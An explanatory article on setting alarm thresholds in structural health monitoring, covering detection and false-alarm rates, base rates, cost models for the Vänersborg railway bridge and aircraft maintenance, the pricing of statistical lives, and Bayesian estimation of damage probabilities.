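# Setting alarms under uncertainty: false alarms, missed damage and maintenance decisions in engineering

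## What an alarm decides and the four ways it can turn out

Structural health monitoring (SHM) uses permanently installed sensors to infer the condition of a structure while it stays in service. Engineers use it on bridges, aircraft, offshore platforms and wind turbines, and a closely related practice, condition monitoring, does the same for rotating machinery. The older alternative is periodic inspection. *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* (Farrar, Dervilis and Worden, 2025) explains that this usually means taking the structure out of operation and examining a place chosen in advance. Permanent sensors remove both restrictions, but they produce readings around the clock, almost all from structures with nothing wrong. Engineers therefore need a rule for deciding which readings justify sending an inspector or stopping traffic, and an alarm is the output of that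 rule. The rule will sometimes stop trains unnecessarily or miss a crack, and much of the engineering lies in choosing how often to accept each error.

### From strain gauge to closed bridge

The Vänersborg Bridge in south-west Sweden is a riveted steel railway bridge over a canal, dating from 1914 to 1916, with a single leaf that swings upward to let ships through. *Dataset for damage detection retrieved from a monitored bridge* (Leander, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) describes the monitoring that began there in autumn 2021, with sixteen strain gauges (which measure how far the steel stretches or shortens), five accelerometers, an inclinometer and a weather station. During an opening late on 9 March 2023, the strain jumped at two gauges on the counterweight truss, SG9 and SG10. Machine-learning software issued an alarm, the bridge manager ordered an emergency inspection, and the inspectors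 found a large crack near the two gauges, through the bottom flange of a truss member and part of its web. The detection led to the bridge's closure, according to CNet's *IoT News, Updates and Insights*.

Several steps lie between the jump in strain and the closed bridge. The gauges deliver 200 readings a second, but none of those readings measures damage. "Sensors cannot measure damage" is one of the axioms of the field that Keith Worden and colleagues published in 2007 and that UC San Diego's monitoring group lists on its site. The resting level of a strain gauge at Vänersborg varies with temperature, so an analyst has to subtract that level before comparing one opening with another. Software can then reduce each opening to a damage index, a number that tends to rise when damage is present. A simple index for the cracked member would be the largest gap between today's strain curve and the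 usual one.

A model then uses the index to estimate how unusual the reading is, or how probable damage is. The alarm threshold is the value at which that estimate triggers a warning. The last step is choosing an action. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, reanalyse the Vänersborg data and reduce the choice to two actions, keeping the bridge open or warning and closing it. Real owners have more options, such as an inspection.

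The owner first has to decide what counts as damage. All materials contain flaws (another of the axioms), so a system that reported every flaw would sound the alarm constantly. It should sound the alarm only when the member has damage that warrants action. Farrar and colleagues include this definition in the first step of designing a monitoring system, and they still list it among the field's open challenges, particularly for new structures with no maintenance history.

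### Four outcomes and four rates

At each decision, the member either has damage that warrants action or does not, and the system either warns or does not. A warning when there is such damage is a correct alarm, as happened at Vänersborg. A warning when there is no such damage is a false alarm. Such damage without a timely warning is missed damage, and no warning when there is no such damage is a correct silence.

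Sorting real events into these classes is hard because someone has to establish whether damage was actually present. Aircraft maintainers use the term "no fault found" when a reported fault leads to a check that turns up nothing. Pelham (2020), in *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, points out that the report may have been mistaken, or the maintainer may have overlooked a real fault and sent a defective machine back into service. Pelham estimates that such events make up 7 to 20 per cent of maintenance work orders, depending on the method. An owner who records every fruitless inspection as a false alarm will therefore overcount false alarms and undercount correct ones.

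Two rates describe the detector. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance of a warning at one decision, given damage of a stated size, because large cracks are generally easier to detect than small ones. The probability of false alarm (PFA) is the chance of a warning at one decision, given that the structure is healthy. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, compute the two in the same way, except that PFA uses the signals that occur when there is no damage. Both rates apply to a single decision, so false alarms add up when decisions are frequent. With a PFA of 5 per cent and one decision a day, a healthy member would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

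The base rate, the probability of damage before anyone sees the latest data, describes the structure, not the detector. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the other three quantities, and it is what the person responding to an alarm needs to know. It is easy to confuse with POD, since both relate alarms to damage, but POD is the share of damaged members that set off an alarm.

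Take 1,000 decisions, with damage present in 1 per cent of them, a POD of 90 per cent and a PFA of 5 per cent:

| | Damage present (10) | No damage (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 correct alarms | 49.5 false alarms |
| No warning | 1 missed damage | 940.5 correct silences |

On average there are 58.5 alarms, of which 9 are true, so the precision is about 15 per cent. The detector is a decent one, and more than five out of six of its alarms are still false, simply because the healthy decisions outnumber the damaged ones by 99 to 1. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. Writing b for the base rate,

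precision = (b × POD) / (b × POD + (1 − b) × PFA).

With the same sensors and threshold, precision falls below 2 per cent if damage is ten times rarer (0.1 per cent) and rises to 67 per cent if it is ten times more common.

An alarm with low precision can still be useful. Here the chance of damage is 1 per cent beforehand, 15 per cent after an alarm and only about 0.1 per cent if no alarm sounds. Whether a 15 per cent chance of a crack justifies an inspection depends on what the inspection and the crack would cost.

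The same arithmetic applies to published results. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, trained a neural network on the healthy part of simulated jet-engine lives and used it to flag departures from normal behaviour. They report high recall (another name for POD) and low false-alarm rates, but an airline cannot work out from those two figures alone how many of its alarms would be true, because that also depends on how rare faults are in its fleet. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, note that cracked aircraft wings are so rare that a low threshold yields an unworkable number of false positives, even though the harm from missing a crack seems to justify a very low one.

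### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides the problem. The system in the table is right in 949.5 decisions out of 1,000, or about 95 per cent. A system that never raised an alarm would be right in 990, every case without damage, so it would score higher despite missing all 10 cases of damage.

The distortion favours the larger class, which in test data is sometimes the damaged one. *Damage detection in railway wheels from impact-induced ultrasonic ring-down* (2026) uses five healthy and seventeen defective wheelsets, and notes that a detector that labelled every wheelset defective would have an accuracy of 0.77 but would never recognise a healthy one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, would be 0.50, no better than tossing a coin.

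Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure of the detector, but it ignores the base rate. The system in the table scores 0.925, and would still do so if damage were a hundred times rarer and almost every alarm were false. POD, PFA and a realistic base rate, stated separately, are more useful to a buyer. *SagnacAssisted Enhanced OTDR for Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for fibre-optic monitoring, similarly notes that good accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmless and destructive events is not enough to show that a system is ready for use, where destructive events are much rarer.

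### Two overlapping curves

No threshold leads to the right decision every time, because healthy and damaged structures can produce the same reading. Farrar and colleagues describe an undamaged bridge whose basic bending shape looked different at 10:00 and 17:30 on the same day because the sun had heated first one side and then the other. Healthy and cracked bridges therefore each produce a range of index values.

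Suppose both spreads are bell curves of equal width. Choose units in which healthy readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and let readings from a member with a crack of a given size average 2.93. Between the two peaks lies a region where either curve could have produced the reading. The PFA is the area under the healthy curve to the right of the threshold, and the POD is the area under the damaged curve to the right of the same line. Sliding the line to the right shrinks both areas and sliding it to the left enlarges both. With damage in 1 per cent of decisions, the results are:

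| Threshold | PFA | POD | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 97% | 9.7 | 157 | 6% |
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 90% | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 82% | 8.2 | 22.5 | 27% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 67% | 6.7 | 6.1 | 52% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 47% | 4.7 | 1.3 | 78% |

The second row is the system from the earlier count. Raising its threshold to 2.5 removes nearly nine in ten false alarms but makes it miss a third of the damage instead of a tenth. The table does not show which row is best, because that depends on costs.

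In practice, engineers know the healthy curve much better than the damaged one, because months of ordinary operation provide data for it, whereas data from damaged structures are scarce. Farrar and colleagues remark that an owner will not crack an aircraft in several ways to train an algorithm. Leander and colleagues published their Vänersborg recordings partly because so few datasets capture real damage to a structure in service. A quoted PFA is therefore often better supported by data than the POD beside it.

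Plotting POD against PFA for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve rises from the lower left corner, where the threshold is too high for any alarm to sound, to the upper right, where it is so low that every case triggers one. A detector that does no better than guessing gives a straight diagonal, and a better one gives a curve that bows further towards the upper left. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, recommend the area under the curve as a measure of how well a detector discriminates. The area runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen damaged case has a higher index than a randomly chosen healthy one.

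The ROC curve helps readers avoid mistaking a change of threshold for a better detector. A supplier who quotes a POD of 97 per cent against a rival's 90 may be selling the same detector with a lower threshold, as the top two rows of the table show. Xia and colleagues therefore allow comparisons of detection capability only at equal PFA. However, neither the ROC curve nor the area under it accounts for the base rate. The area for the two bell curves above is 0.98, which looks excellent, but at a PFA of 5 per cent that detector produces more than five false alarms for every true one.

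### Reducing both errors at once

Moving the threshold only moves the system along its ROC curve. Reaching a higher curve requires readings whose distributions in the healthy and damaged states overlap less.

Suppose a second gauge on the same member gives an equally good index, with errors independent of the first. Averaging the two indices narrows both bell curves by a factor of √2, so their peaks are 4.14 standard deviations apart instead of 2.93. A suitable threshold then gives a PFA of 1 per cent and a POD of 96.5 per cent. In 1,000 decisions there would be roughly ten true alarms and ten false ones, compared with nine true and fifty false for the single gauge.

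Two real gauges would probably gain less than this, because the sun warms both and their errors rise and fall together. A thermometer may then help more than another gauge. Sánchez and colleagues use a similar method for engines that run under varying conditions. They predict what each sensor should read under the current conditions and subtract that from the actual reading, which exposes trends that the changing conditions had hidden.

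### A threshold on a measurement or on a probability

So far the threshold has been a value of the damage index. It can instead be a probability, so that the system warns whenever the chance of damage, given the data, reaches a set level. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. Lowering the threshold from a 5 per cent to a 2 per cent probability of cancer might raise the share of cancers detected from 80 to 95 per cent, and the share of healthy women who get a false positive from 20 to 50 per cent. The trade-off is the same, but the threshold is now a probability that a patient or a bridge owner can weigh against the consequences of a false alarm or a miss.

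For a single index and a fixed base rate, the two kinds of threshold are interchangeable. In the bell-curve example a reading of exactly 1.645 is 1.7 times as likely from a damaged member as from a healthy one. With a base rate of 1 per cent, that makes the probability of damage 1.7 per cent. (The precision of 15 per cent is an average over all the alarms, including readings far above the line; an alarm that only just crosses it is much weaker evidence.)

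A threshold fixed on the index and one fixed on the probability of damage are no longer equivalent when the base rate changes. Suppose a heavy overload has raised the prior chance of damage in the member to 10 per cent. The same reading of 1.645 now implies a 16 per cent probability of damage. The index threshold stays the same, but a probability threshold of 1.7 per cent now corresponds to an index of only 0.83, so a system using it warns on much weaker readings, as it should if the costs have not changed.

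The event that the probability refers to also matters. Li and colleagues set their threshold on the predicted risk that the structure will fail over a coming period, and for the two gauges nearest the Vänersborg crack the best value was about 6.2 in 10,000. That figure is a tolerable risk of failure, not a strain at which the steel becomes unsafe. Under their assumed costs, and looking no more than about a month ahead, the crack would not have triggered an immediate warning. They attribute this to the crack's limited severity and to the cost model. Their calculation used later recorded openings in place of a forecast, so it is a retrospective demonstration. The actual system did raise an alarm, because the strain had departed sharply from normal. The two results are compatible because a reading can justify an urgent inspection without showing that failure is near enough to justify closing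 the line.

A designer needs less information to set a threshold on a measurement, because healthy data alone are enough to set the PFA. A threshold on a probability also requires a base rate and a model of how damage changes the readings. If either is badly wrong, a stated probability of 2 per cent may really be 10 per cent.

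## Putting a price on false alarms and missed damage

A probability of damage is of little use to a bridge owner who has not put a cost on each of the four outcomes. The costs need not be exact, because the decision depends mainly on the ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of missed damage. Even to make a rough estimate, the owner has to state which losses count and what an alarm would lead to.

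### What belongs in each outcome

Engineers can assign zero cost to the case where there is no damage and no alarm. The cost of a false alarm is then the cost of responding to it, which includes the inspectors' time, the hours a bridge or machine stands idle, detours, and sometimes the needless removal of a sound part. Repeated false alarms also reduce operators' trust, a loss that is hard to price.

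A correct alarm costs money too, since the owner still has to inspect and repair. The price of missed damage is therefore the extra loss compared with catching the damage in time. That loss usually comes from a bigger repair and a longer closure later on, but occasionally from a collapse.

Write F for the cost of a false alarm, M for the extra cost of missing damage, and p for the probability of damage. Acting wastes F if there is no damage, and doing nothing loses M if there is. Acting is cheaper on average when

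p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If M is nine times F, the break-even probability is 10 per cent. Costs that the owner pays either way do not change it. In *The modeling of risk perception in the use of structural health monitoring*, Chadha, Ramancha and colleagues (2023) set the cost of the monitoring system at 5 per cent of the cost of failure and include it in both of the actions they compare, so it cannot affect the choice between them.

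### A railway bridge, item by item

Li and colleagues give a complete set of prices for the Vänersborg Bridge. If the bridge fails without a warning, they count four costs:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | €5,000 per m² × 42 m × 5.35 m | €1.1m |
| Deaths | €1.67m × 10 people | €16.7m |
| Running trains on the detour | €13 per km × 50 km × 10 trains a day × 365 days | €2.4m |
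| Lost time | €1,065 per hour × half an hour × 10 trains a day × 365 days | €1.9m |

The €13 is an average of €10 per kilometre for passenger trains and €20 for freight trains, which make up 30 per cent of traffic. The €1,065 uses the same weights to average the value of an hour of a train's time, which is €15 for each of the 100 people on a passenger train and €50 in total for a freight train. The detour takes half an hour because trains cover its 50 km at 100 km/h.

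The total is €22.1 million, and deaths account for three-quarters of it. Closing the bridge after a warning avoids the deaths and the rebuilding but still incurs the last two items, €4.3 million in all. Li and colleagues treat the chance that a closed bridge will fail as negligible, because the crack stops growing without traffic. So F is €4.3 million and M is €17.8 million, about four times as much. In a single choice between closing the bridge and leaving it open, closing it is cheaper only if the chance of failure exceeds 19.5 per cent.

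Some inputs have little effect on the price of closure. Leander and colleagues describe the traffic as commuter trains with occasional freight, so a 30 per cent share of freight looks high. Reducing it to 10 per cent lowers the running costs to €2.0 million but raises the cost of lost time to €2.5 million, because more trains carry passengers. The price of closure rises only from €4.3 million to €4.5 million.

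The number of deaths matters far more. Li and colleagues assume ten in every failure, but the strain at Vänersborg jumped while the leaf was opening for a ship, when no train could have been on the span. A failure at such a moment might kill nobody. It would then cost €5.4 million, and closing the bridge would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were above 79 per cent. Norway's Randklev railway bridge failed in this cheaper way in August 2023, when part of it fell into a swollen river. According to Bridgeweb, the rail agency Bane Nor had closed the line two days before the damage occurred, so nobody was in danger.

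### The first response sets the price of a false alarm

The break-even of 19.5 per cent is high because Li and colleagues assume that a warning closes the bridge for 365 days, the same period as after a collapse. An owner whose inspectors found nothing wrong would reopen it much sooner. On the same figures, one day of closure costs about €11,800.

Suppose the first response is a one-day closure with an inspection that costs €10,000, so that F is about €22,000. Suppose also that the inspectors find nine out of ten cracks that would otherwise bring the bridge down, and that the owner closes the bridge for a year when they find one. The inspection then pays for itself once the chance of failure exceeds 0.14 per cent, about 140 times lower than the previous threshold. The threshold is lower only because the owner no longer closes the line for a year after every alarm.

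Li and colleagues report a still lower threshold, about 6.2 in 10,000. Their prices give 19.5 per cent for a single choice, which is some 300 times higher. The two figures need not agree, because the reported one comes from simulating a series of decisions while the risk grows, but the prices alone do not explain so wide a gap. A closure of one day would give 5.3 in 10,000, much closer to the reported figure, though this may be a coincidence.

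These percentages are all probabilities of collapse. An alarm based on the probability of damage needs a smaller M, because most cracks do not cause a collapse before somebody finds them. Suppose a missed crack has a 5 per cent chance of causing a collapse. Otherwise, a routine inspection finds it later, when the repair costs €100,000 more and closes the bridge for 30 more days. M is then about €1.5 million.

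At these prices, an inspection is well worth making after an alarm from the detector that gave a 15 per cent chance of damage. It costs €22,000 and saves about €210,000 on average, even though most of the alarms are false. A year's closure is not worthwhile, because the chance of collapse is still below 1 per cent. But with one decision a day, this detector would produce 18 false alarms a year, and inspecting after each of them would cost about €390,000 in total.

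### Removing sound parts from aircraft

In aviation, a false alarm typically leads mechanics to remove a component that turns out to be serviceable. Hall (2019), in *Assessing the Benefits of Advanced Analytics on Maintenance Processes and Costs*, a Boeing presentation, compares the cost of these "no fault found" events with the cost of avoidable unscheduled maintenance, but gives no amounts. The cost of unscheduled maintenance includes flight disruption, urgent shipping of parts to a grounded aircraft, and unplanned labour.

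Pelham quotes an industry estimate of $200,000 per aircraft per year for no-fault-found events, and another of $2 billion a year for the US Department of Defense. An alarm designer needs the cost per event, so the airline has to divide the annual cost per aircraft by its own count of events. If each aircraft has twenty events a year, the first estimate comes to $10,000 per event, which is the false-alarm cost F. If an unscheduled removal costs the airline $60,000 more than a planned one, the missed-damage cost M is six times F, and an alert is worth acting on when it has at least a one in seven chance of being right. The airline has to apply that threshold to the probability for each alert rather than to the supplier's average precision.

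An airline can estimate how many sound parts it removes by comparing two figures it probably already has, the mean time between unscheduled removals and the mean time between failures. SKYbrary's *Mean Time Between Unscheduled Removal (MTBUR)* (2024) defines the first as a fleet's flight hours divided by the number of unscheduled removals of a component. It is usually shorter than the second because some of the removed parts had not failed. If a fleet flies 100,000 hours with 50 unscheduled removals and 40 confirmed failures, the two figures are 2,000 and 2,500 hours, and a fifth of the removals were apparently needless.

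Unnecessary maintenance has two further costs that are easy to leave out. Pelham points out that it can speed up wear and gives mechanics another opportunity to make a mistake. It also makes the aircraft unavailable while the work goes on, which Hockley and Lacey (2016), in *A research study of no fault found in the Royal Air Force*, describe as a continuing problem for that service. An alert, meanwhile, saves nothing unless the airline can act on it. If the spare part is on another continent, for example, the removal will be unscheduled anyway.

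### Pricing deaths

The largest and most disputed item in the bridge calculation is the value of a statistical life. Economists base it on how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not on the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay 405 kronor to lower their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 40.5 million kronor to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be 40.5 million kronor.

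The Swedish Transport Administration also values a road death at about €3.9 million, a figure it raised from 24 million kronor in 2018, according to The Local's *Sweden’s traffic regulator increases 'value' of road safety* (2018). IHE's *Vägtrafikolyckor* (2016), a Swedish health economics report, says that the official accident values combine a material cost with a valuation of the risk. The risk valuation makes up most of the total. In the Swedish railway values for 2000 that Nilsson tabulates, it accounts for 13 million of the 14.3 million kronor for a death.

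Li and colleagues value a statistical life at €1.67 million, less than half the 2018 road value of €3.9 million. Using the road value instead doubles the cost of failure to €44.4 million and halves the break-even probability for a year's closure to 9.7 per cent. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets a much higher value, $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025.

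One objection is that willingness to pay depends on income, so the method values safety less in poorer places. Li and colleagues use the same value for a death on a Chinese bridge as on the Swedish one, which avoids this problem, but they price an hour of a passenger's time at €5.70 in China and €15 in Sweden. Age raises a similar problem. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, then returned to a single value in February 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

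Any threshold implies a price for the deaths it is meant to prevent, even though some people object to pricing deaths at all. An owner who refuses to name a price, but closes the bridge for a year only when the chance of failure exceeds 5 per cent, is acting as if each of the ten deaths cost about €8 million. Stating the price at least lets other people argue with it.

The objection is stronger when the risk is large or poorly understood. Willingness to pay for a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 is a poor guide to what passengers would accept on a bridge with a one in ten chance of collapse. Norway's Tretten Bridge, which collapsed in 2022, is an example of a poorly understood risk. After another bridge collapsed in 2016, the public roads administration redid the structural calculations for Tretten and found serious faults, including joints overloaded in block shear, in which a block of material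 tears out around the fasteners. It did not follow them up systematically. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Sub-report 2 on the collapse of Tretten bridge on 15 August 2022* (2024) concludes that the administration should have closed the bridge or restricted traffic immediately in 2016, because precaution should govern when the consequences may be extensive and knowledge is inadequate. An owner can combine the two approaches by minimising expected cost while the estimated probability of collapse stays below a fixed ceiling, and closing the bridge whenever the estimate exceeds the ceiling or nobody can produce a credible one.

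### Costs that fall on different people and change over time

Different parties bear parts of the €22.1 million. Passengers have the most at stake but no part in deciding whether to close the line. Suppose the bridge owner pays only for rebuilding and a train operator pays only for running trains on the detour. Closure costs the owner nothing, so the owner would close the line at the slightest suspicion. The operator pays the same €2.4 million after a closure as after a collapse, so it would never gain from closing.

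A public owner should therefore add up everybody's losses and note who pays each one. Recording who pays helps to prevent double counting. For example, compensation that an operator pays to delayed passengers makes up for lost time that the calculation already includes, so adding it would count the same loss twice. Recording who pays also helps to identify contracts that might encourage bad decisions. If a supplier repairs an airline's components for a fixed fee, the supplier pays for a needless removal and the airline pays for a cancelled flight, so the two will want different thresholds.

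Many of the amounts are also uncertain. When the owner can estimate only a range for the cost of failure, Chadha and colleagues suggest giving that cost a probability distribution and averaging over it. If the owner wants the lowest expected cost and the other costs stay fixed, the decision depends only on the mean of that distribution. But the mean can be far from the most likely value. If nine failures in ten would kill nobody and the tenth would kill 100 people, the mean is ten deaths per failure, but an owner who entered the most likely number would enter zero.

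Prices also go out of date. The US value of a statistical life rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The Swedish Transport Administration revises its values mainly every four years, with smaller changes every two (Broberg 2026, *ASEK 8.1*). It now keeps them in a spreadsheet, separate from the report explaining the principles (Broberg 2024, *ASEK 8.0*). Designers of alarm systems could likewise keep prices separate from the software, so that a new price leads to a new threshold without anyone rewriting code. Operating conditions can change faster than official values. BCG's *Six strategies improve airline maintenance* reports that maintenance-related cancellations per thousand departures have risen two- to threefold since the start of the pandemic. An airline with fewer spare aircraft than before loses more from each missed fault, so a threshold based on its old costs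 will be too high.

### Managers who are averse to risk

If the aim is to minimise expected cost, a certain loss of €1 million is as bad as a one in ten chance of losing €10 million. Many managers would pay extra to avoid the second. Chadha and colleagues used a computer model of the Greenup miter gate to examine how much such attitudes to risk could change maintenance decisions. The gate is one of the large hinged gates that close a navigation lock on the Ohio River. The damage is a gap where the gate has lost contact with its supporting wall. The gap is under water, so engineers have to infer its length from strain gauges.

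The manager can do nothing, or shut the lock, inspect it and repair the gate if necessary. Chadha and colleagues set the cost of doing nothing at zero when there is no gap and at $1 million when the gap reaches 180 inches and failure is imminent. Shutting the lock costs $150,000 if the gate is sound and $400,000 if it needs major repair. Both costs rise linearly with the gap and are equal at 36 inches, where a manager who considers only expected cost would switch from waiting to shutting the lock.

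To represent other attitudes, they bent the two lines with a logarithmic formula while keeping the end points fixed. For a risk-averse manager, moderate damage feels almost as costly as severe damage, and for a risk-seeking one it feels almost harmless. They then simulated strain readings for five gaps, of 10, 50, 90, 130 and 170 inches, and computed what each manager would do:

| Manager | Switches to shutting at | Simulated gaps at which the expected costs favour shutting |
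|---|---|---|
| Extremely risk-averse | 0.5 inches | All five |
| Moderately risk-averse | 12 inches | 50 and above |
| Neutral | 36 inches | 50 and above |
| Moderately risk-seeking | 81 inches | 90 and above |
| Extremely risk-seeking | 146 inches | 170 only |

The last entry differs from the paper's own list of decisions, in which the extreme risk-seeker also shuts the lock at 130 inches. But the expected costs in the same paper are lower for waiting ($238,000) than for shutting ($247,000).

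The study assumed these attitudes rather than measuring them in real managers, so it cannot show how cautious an owner's staff are. It does show that people who agree on the data and on the costs at both extremes can still disagree about a half-damaged gate. The moderately averse manager and the neutral one make the same five decisions, but they would disagree over a gap of 25 inches.

Whether an owner should be risk-averse depends on how large a loss it can absorb. A national agency with thousands of bridges can spread an occasional financial loss, and extra caution at each bridge would raise its total costs. A small company that a single failure would bankrupt has good reason to pay for caution. Chadha and colleagues suggest that an organisation could publish a set of cost curves for different levels of risk tolerance and choose one openly. This would also make it harder to count caution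 twice, as when one engineer inflates the cost of failure "to be safe" and another then lowers the threshold for the same reason.

### When only a range can be agreed

Suppose the parties agree only that missing damage costs between 20 and 200 times as much as a false alarm. The break-even probability of damage is then 4.8 per cent for the lower ratio and 0.5 per cent for the higher. All the parties would inspect above 4.8 per cent, and none would below 0.5 per cent. With the earlier detector, the average chance of damage is 15 per cent after an alarm and about 0.1 per cent without one, so their disagreement wouldn't change the decision at either average. It could change the decision for individual readings near the threshold, such as the one that implied a 1.7 per cent chance.

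In that middle band, the owner can first look for a cheaper response, such as a drone flight or a speed restriction, which lowers F and may bring the whole range below the estimated probability. If there is none, one defensible rule is to choose the action with the smaller worst-case regret, where regret is the extra expected cost compared with the better action. For the 1.7 per cent reading, if a false alarm costs one unit, inspecting costs 0.98 units on average. Doing nothing costs an average of 0.34 units if the true ratio is 20 and 3.4 if it is 200. The worst-case regret is therefore 0.64 units for inspecting and 2.4 for doing nothing, so under this rule the owner should inspect.

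With two actions and a fixed price for a false alarm, this rule means using the midpoint of the range, a ratio of 110 to 1, which gives a break-even probability of 0.9 per cent. The midpoint depends mostly on the high end of the range, so the parties should spend most of their time debating that end. If they cannot agree on any upper limit because some of them refuse to put a price on deaths, there is no midpoint, and the owner has to set a maximum probability of collapse instead.

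## Getting a probability of damage that can be trusted

Given the costs worked out earlier for a missed crack in the Vänersborg Bridge, an inspection is worthwhile once the chance of damage exceeds about 1.4 per cent. If a model puts the chance at 0.5 per cent when it is really 3 per cent, an error of only 2.5 percentage points will lead the owner to skip a worthwhile inspection. An alarm system therefore needs a model that estimates small probabilities accurately, and its designers have to allow for the ways the model may be wrong.

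### From a reading to a probability

Bayes' theorem converts a base rate and a reading into a new probability of damage. Written with odds, it is

odds of damage after the reading = odds before it × (chance of the reading with damage / chance of the reading without damage).

In the earlier bell-curve example, a reading of 3.0 is about 90 times as likely from the cracked member, whose readings average 2.93, as from a healthy one. With a base rate of 1 per cent, the odds of damage start at 1 to 99 and rise to 90 to 99, which is a probability of 48 per cent.

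That calculation treats 2.93 as known, but an engineer would have estimated it from a handful of damaged specimens, or from none. Suppose the true average could equally well be 2 or 4. The same reading of 3.0 is then only 55 times as likely with damage as without, and the probability of damage falls to 36 per cent. This figure averages over the values that the unknown parameter could take instead of relying on a single best estimate.

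Silionis and Anyfantis (2024), in *On decision-theoretic model assessment for structural deterioration monitoring*, set out the same procedure for a whole structure. The engineer starts with a prior distribution over the unknown quantities, such as the remaining thickness of a corroded plate. A structural model predicts the strain for each possible thickness, and the likelihood measures how closely each prediction matches the measured strain. The prior multiplied by the likelihood, scaled to total one, is the posterior distribution. The scaling factor can rarely be calculated exactly, so a computer draws thousands of samples from the posterior instead. The probability that the stress exceeds a limit is then an average over those samples.

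The estimated probability still depends on the structural model, and drawing more samples from one model can't show that another would give a different estimate. Silionis and Anyfantis point out that two models can explain the measured strains equally well but differ in how accurately they estimate the chance of exceeding a limit. They tested their approach on a specimen that they bent while corroding it, and found that prior knowledge of the form of the deterioration was critical.

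### An 8 mm crack and a 12 mm limit

Suppose a monitoring system estimates that a crack is 8 mm long, and the owner must act if it is longer than 12 mm. If the error in the estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the limit is four standard deviations away and the chance that the crack exceeds it is about 0.003 per cent. If the standard deviation is 3 mm, the limit is only 1.33 standard deviations away and the chance is about 9 per cent. The best estimate is 8 mm in both cases, but if the break-even probability is 1.4 per cent, the owner should leave the crack alone in the first case and send an inspector in the second.

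The larger spread could arise from five models that are all consistent with the available data but estimate the crack at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 mm. Each model allows for measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The average estimate is 8 mm. The total variance is the average of the models' own variances (1 mm²) plus the variance of their estimates around 8 mm (8 mm²), which gives 9 mm², or a standard deviation of 3 mm. An engineer who used only the middle model would report a standard deviation of 1 mm.

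The two parts of the sum correspond to the two kinds of predictive uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation, such as sensor noise, that remains however much data the engineer collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or a wrong model, so better data can reduce it.

Whether a source of variation counts as random scatter or as a fixed unknown error depends on whether one is considering many sensors or a single one. Xia and colleagues list differences between sensors, between adhesive joints and between cracks among the sources of variation in monitoring signals. Even cracks of nominally the same length can give very different signals. For someone buying a thousand gauges, the differences between gauges are random scatter, but for one gauge glued to one truss, that difference is a fixed unknown error that averaging a million of its readings will not remove.

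Very small probabilities also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the error curve. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavier tails than a bell curve. With the same average and a standard deviation of 1 mm, it gives a 0.3 per cent chance that the crack exceeds 12 mm, about 100 times the bell curve's 0.003 per cent. With a standard deviation of 3 mm, switching from the bell curve to the t distribution only lowers the chance from 9 to 5 per cent. An owner should therefore be more suspicious of a stated 0.003 per cent than of a stated 9 per cent.

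### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process fits a curve, here crack length against damage index, and gives a spread at every point along it. The engineer first specifies how much crack lengths vary and how quickly the curve can bend. Those two choices determine how strongly the crack lengths at any two index values are correlated. Each measured specimen then narrows the range of possible curves near it. For a single specimen, the remaining variance at another index value is

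s² − (r × s²)² / (s² + n²),

where s is the prior standard deviation, n is the measurement error and r is the correlation between the two points. With s at 4 mm and n at 1 mm, the remaining standard deviation is 0.97 mm at the specimen's own index value. It is 3.5 mm where the correlation has dropped to one half, and still 4 mm far away.

The method is attractive mainly because its uncertainty grows as it predicts further from the data. *Data-Driven Structural State Estimation via Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process Models* (2025) describes how researchers who send ultrasonic waves through structures use it to turn damage indices into damage estimates with confidence bounds.

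The exact method is slow on large training sets. It uses a table of correlations between every pair of training points, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of points, so ten times the data needs a thousand times the computation.

Another limitation is that the formula for the spread does not use the measured crack lengths. As long as the engineer's initial choices stay fixed, the spread depends on where the specimens lie, not on whether their results were surprising. If the true curve bends faster than the engineer assumed, the stated spread will be too narrow. Far from any data, the estimate also returns to the prior average. If that average is zero, a completely unfamiliar reading produces an estimate of no crack, and only the wide spread shows that the estimate is unreliable.

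### Bayesian neural networks and a test on carbon fibre

An ordinary neural network learns one value for each of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead. To make a prediction, the software draws a set of weights from these distributions, computes the output and repeats this many times. The spread of the outputs represents the epistemic uncertainty.

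Finding the distribution of the weights is difficult because a network may have many thousands of them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, is accurate but slow. Variational inference is faster, but it only finds the closest match within a simple family of distributions. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs even less computation. It trains one ordinary network and randomly switches off some of the network's units for each prediction.

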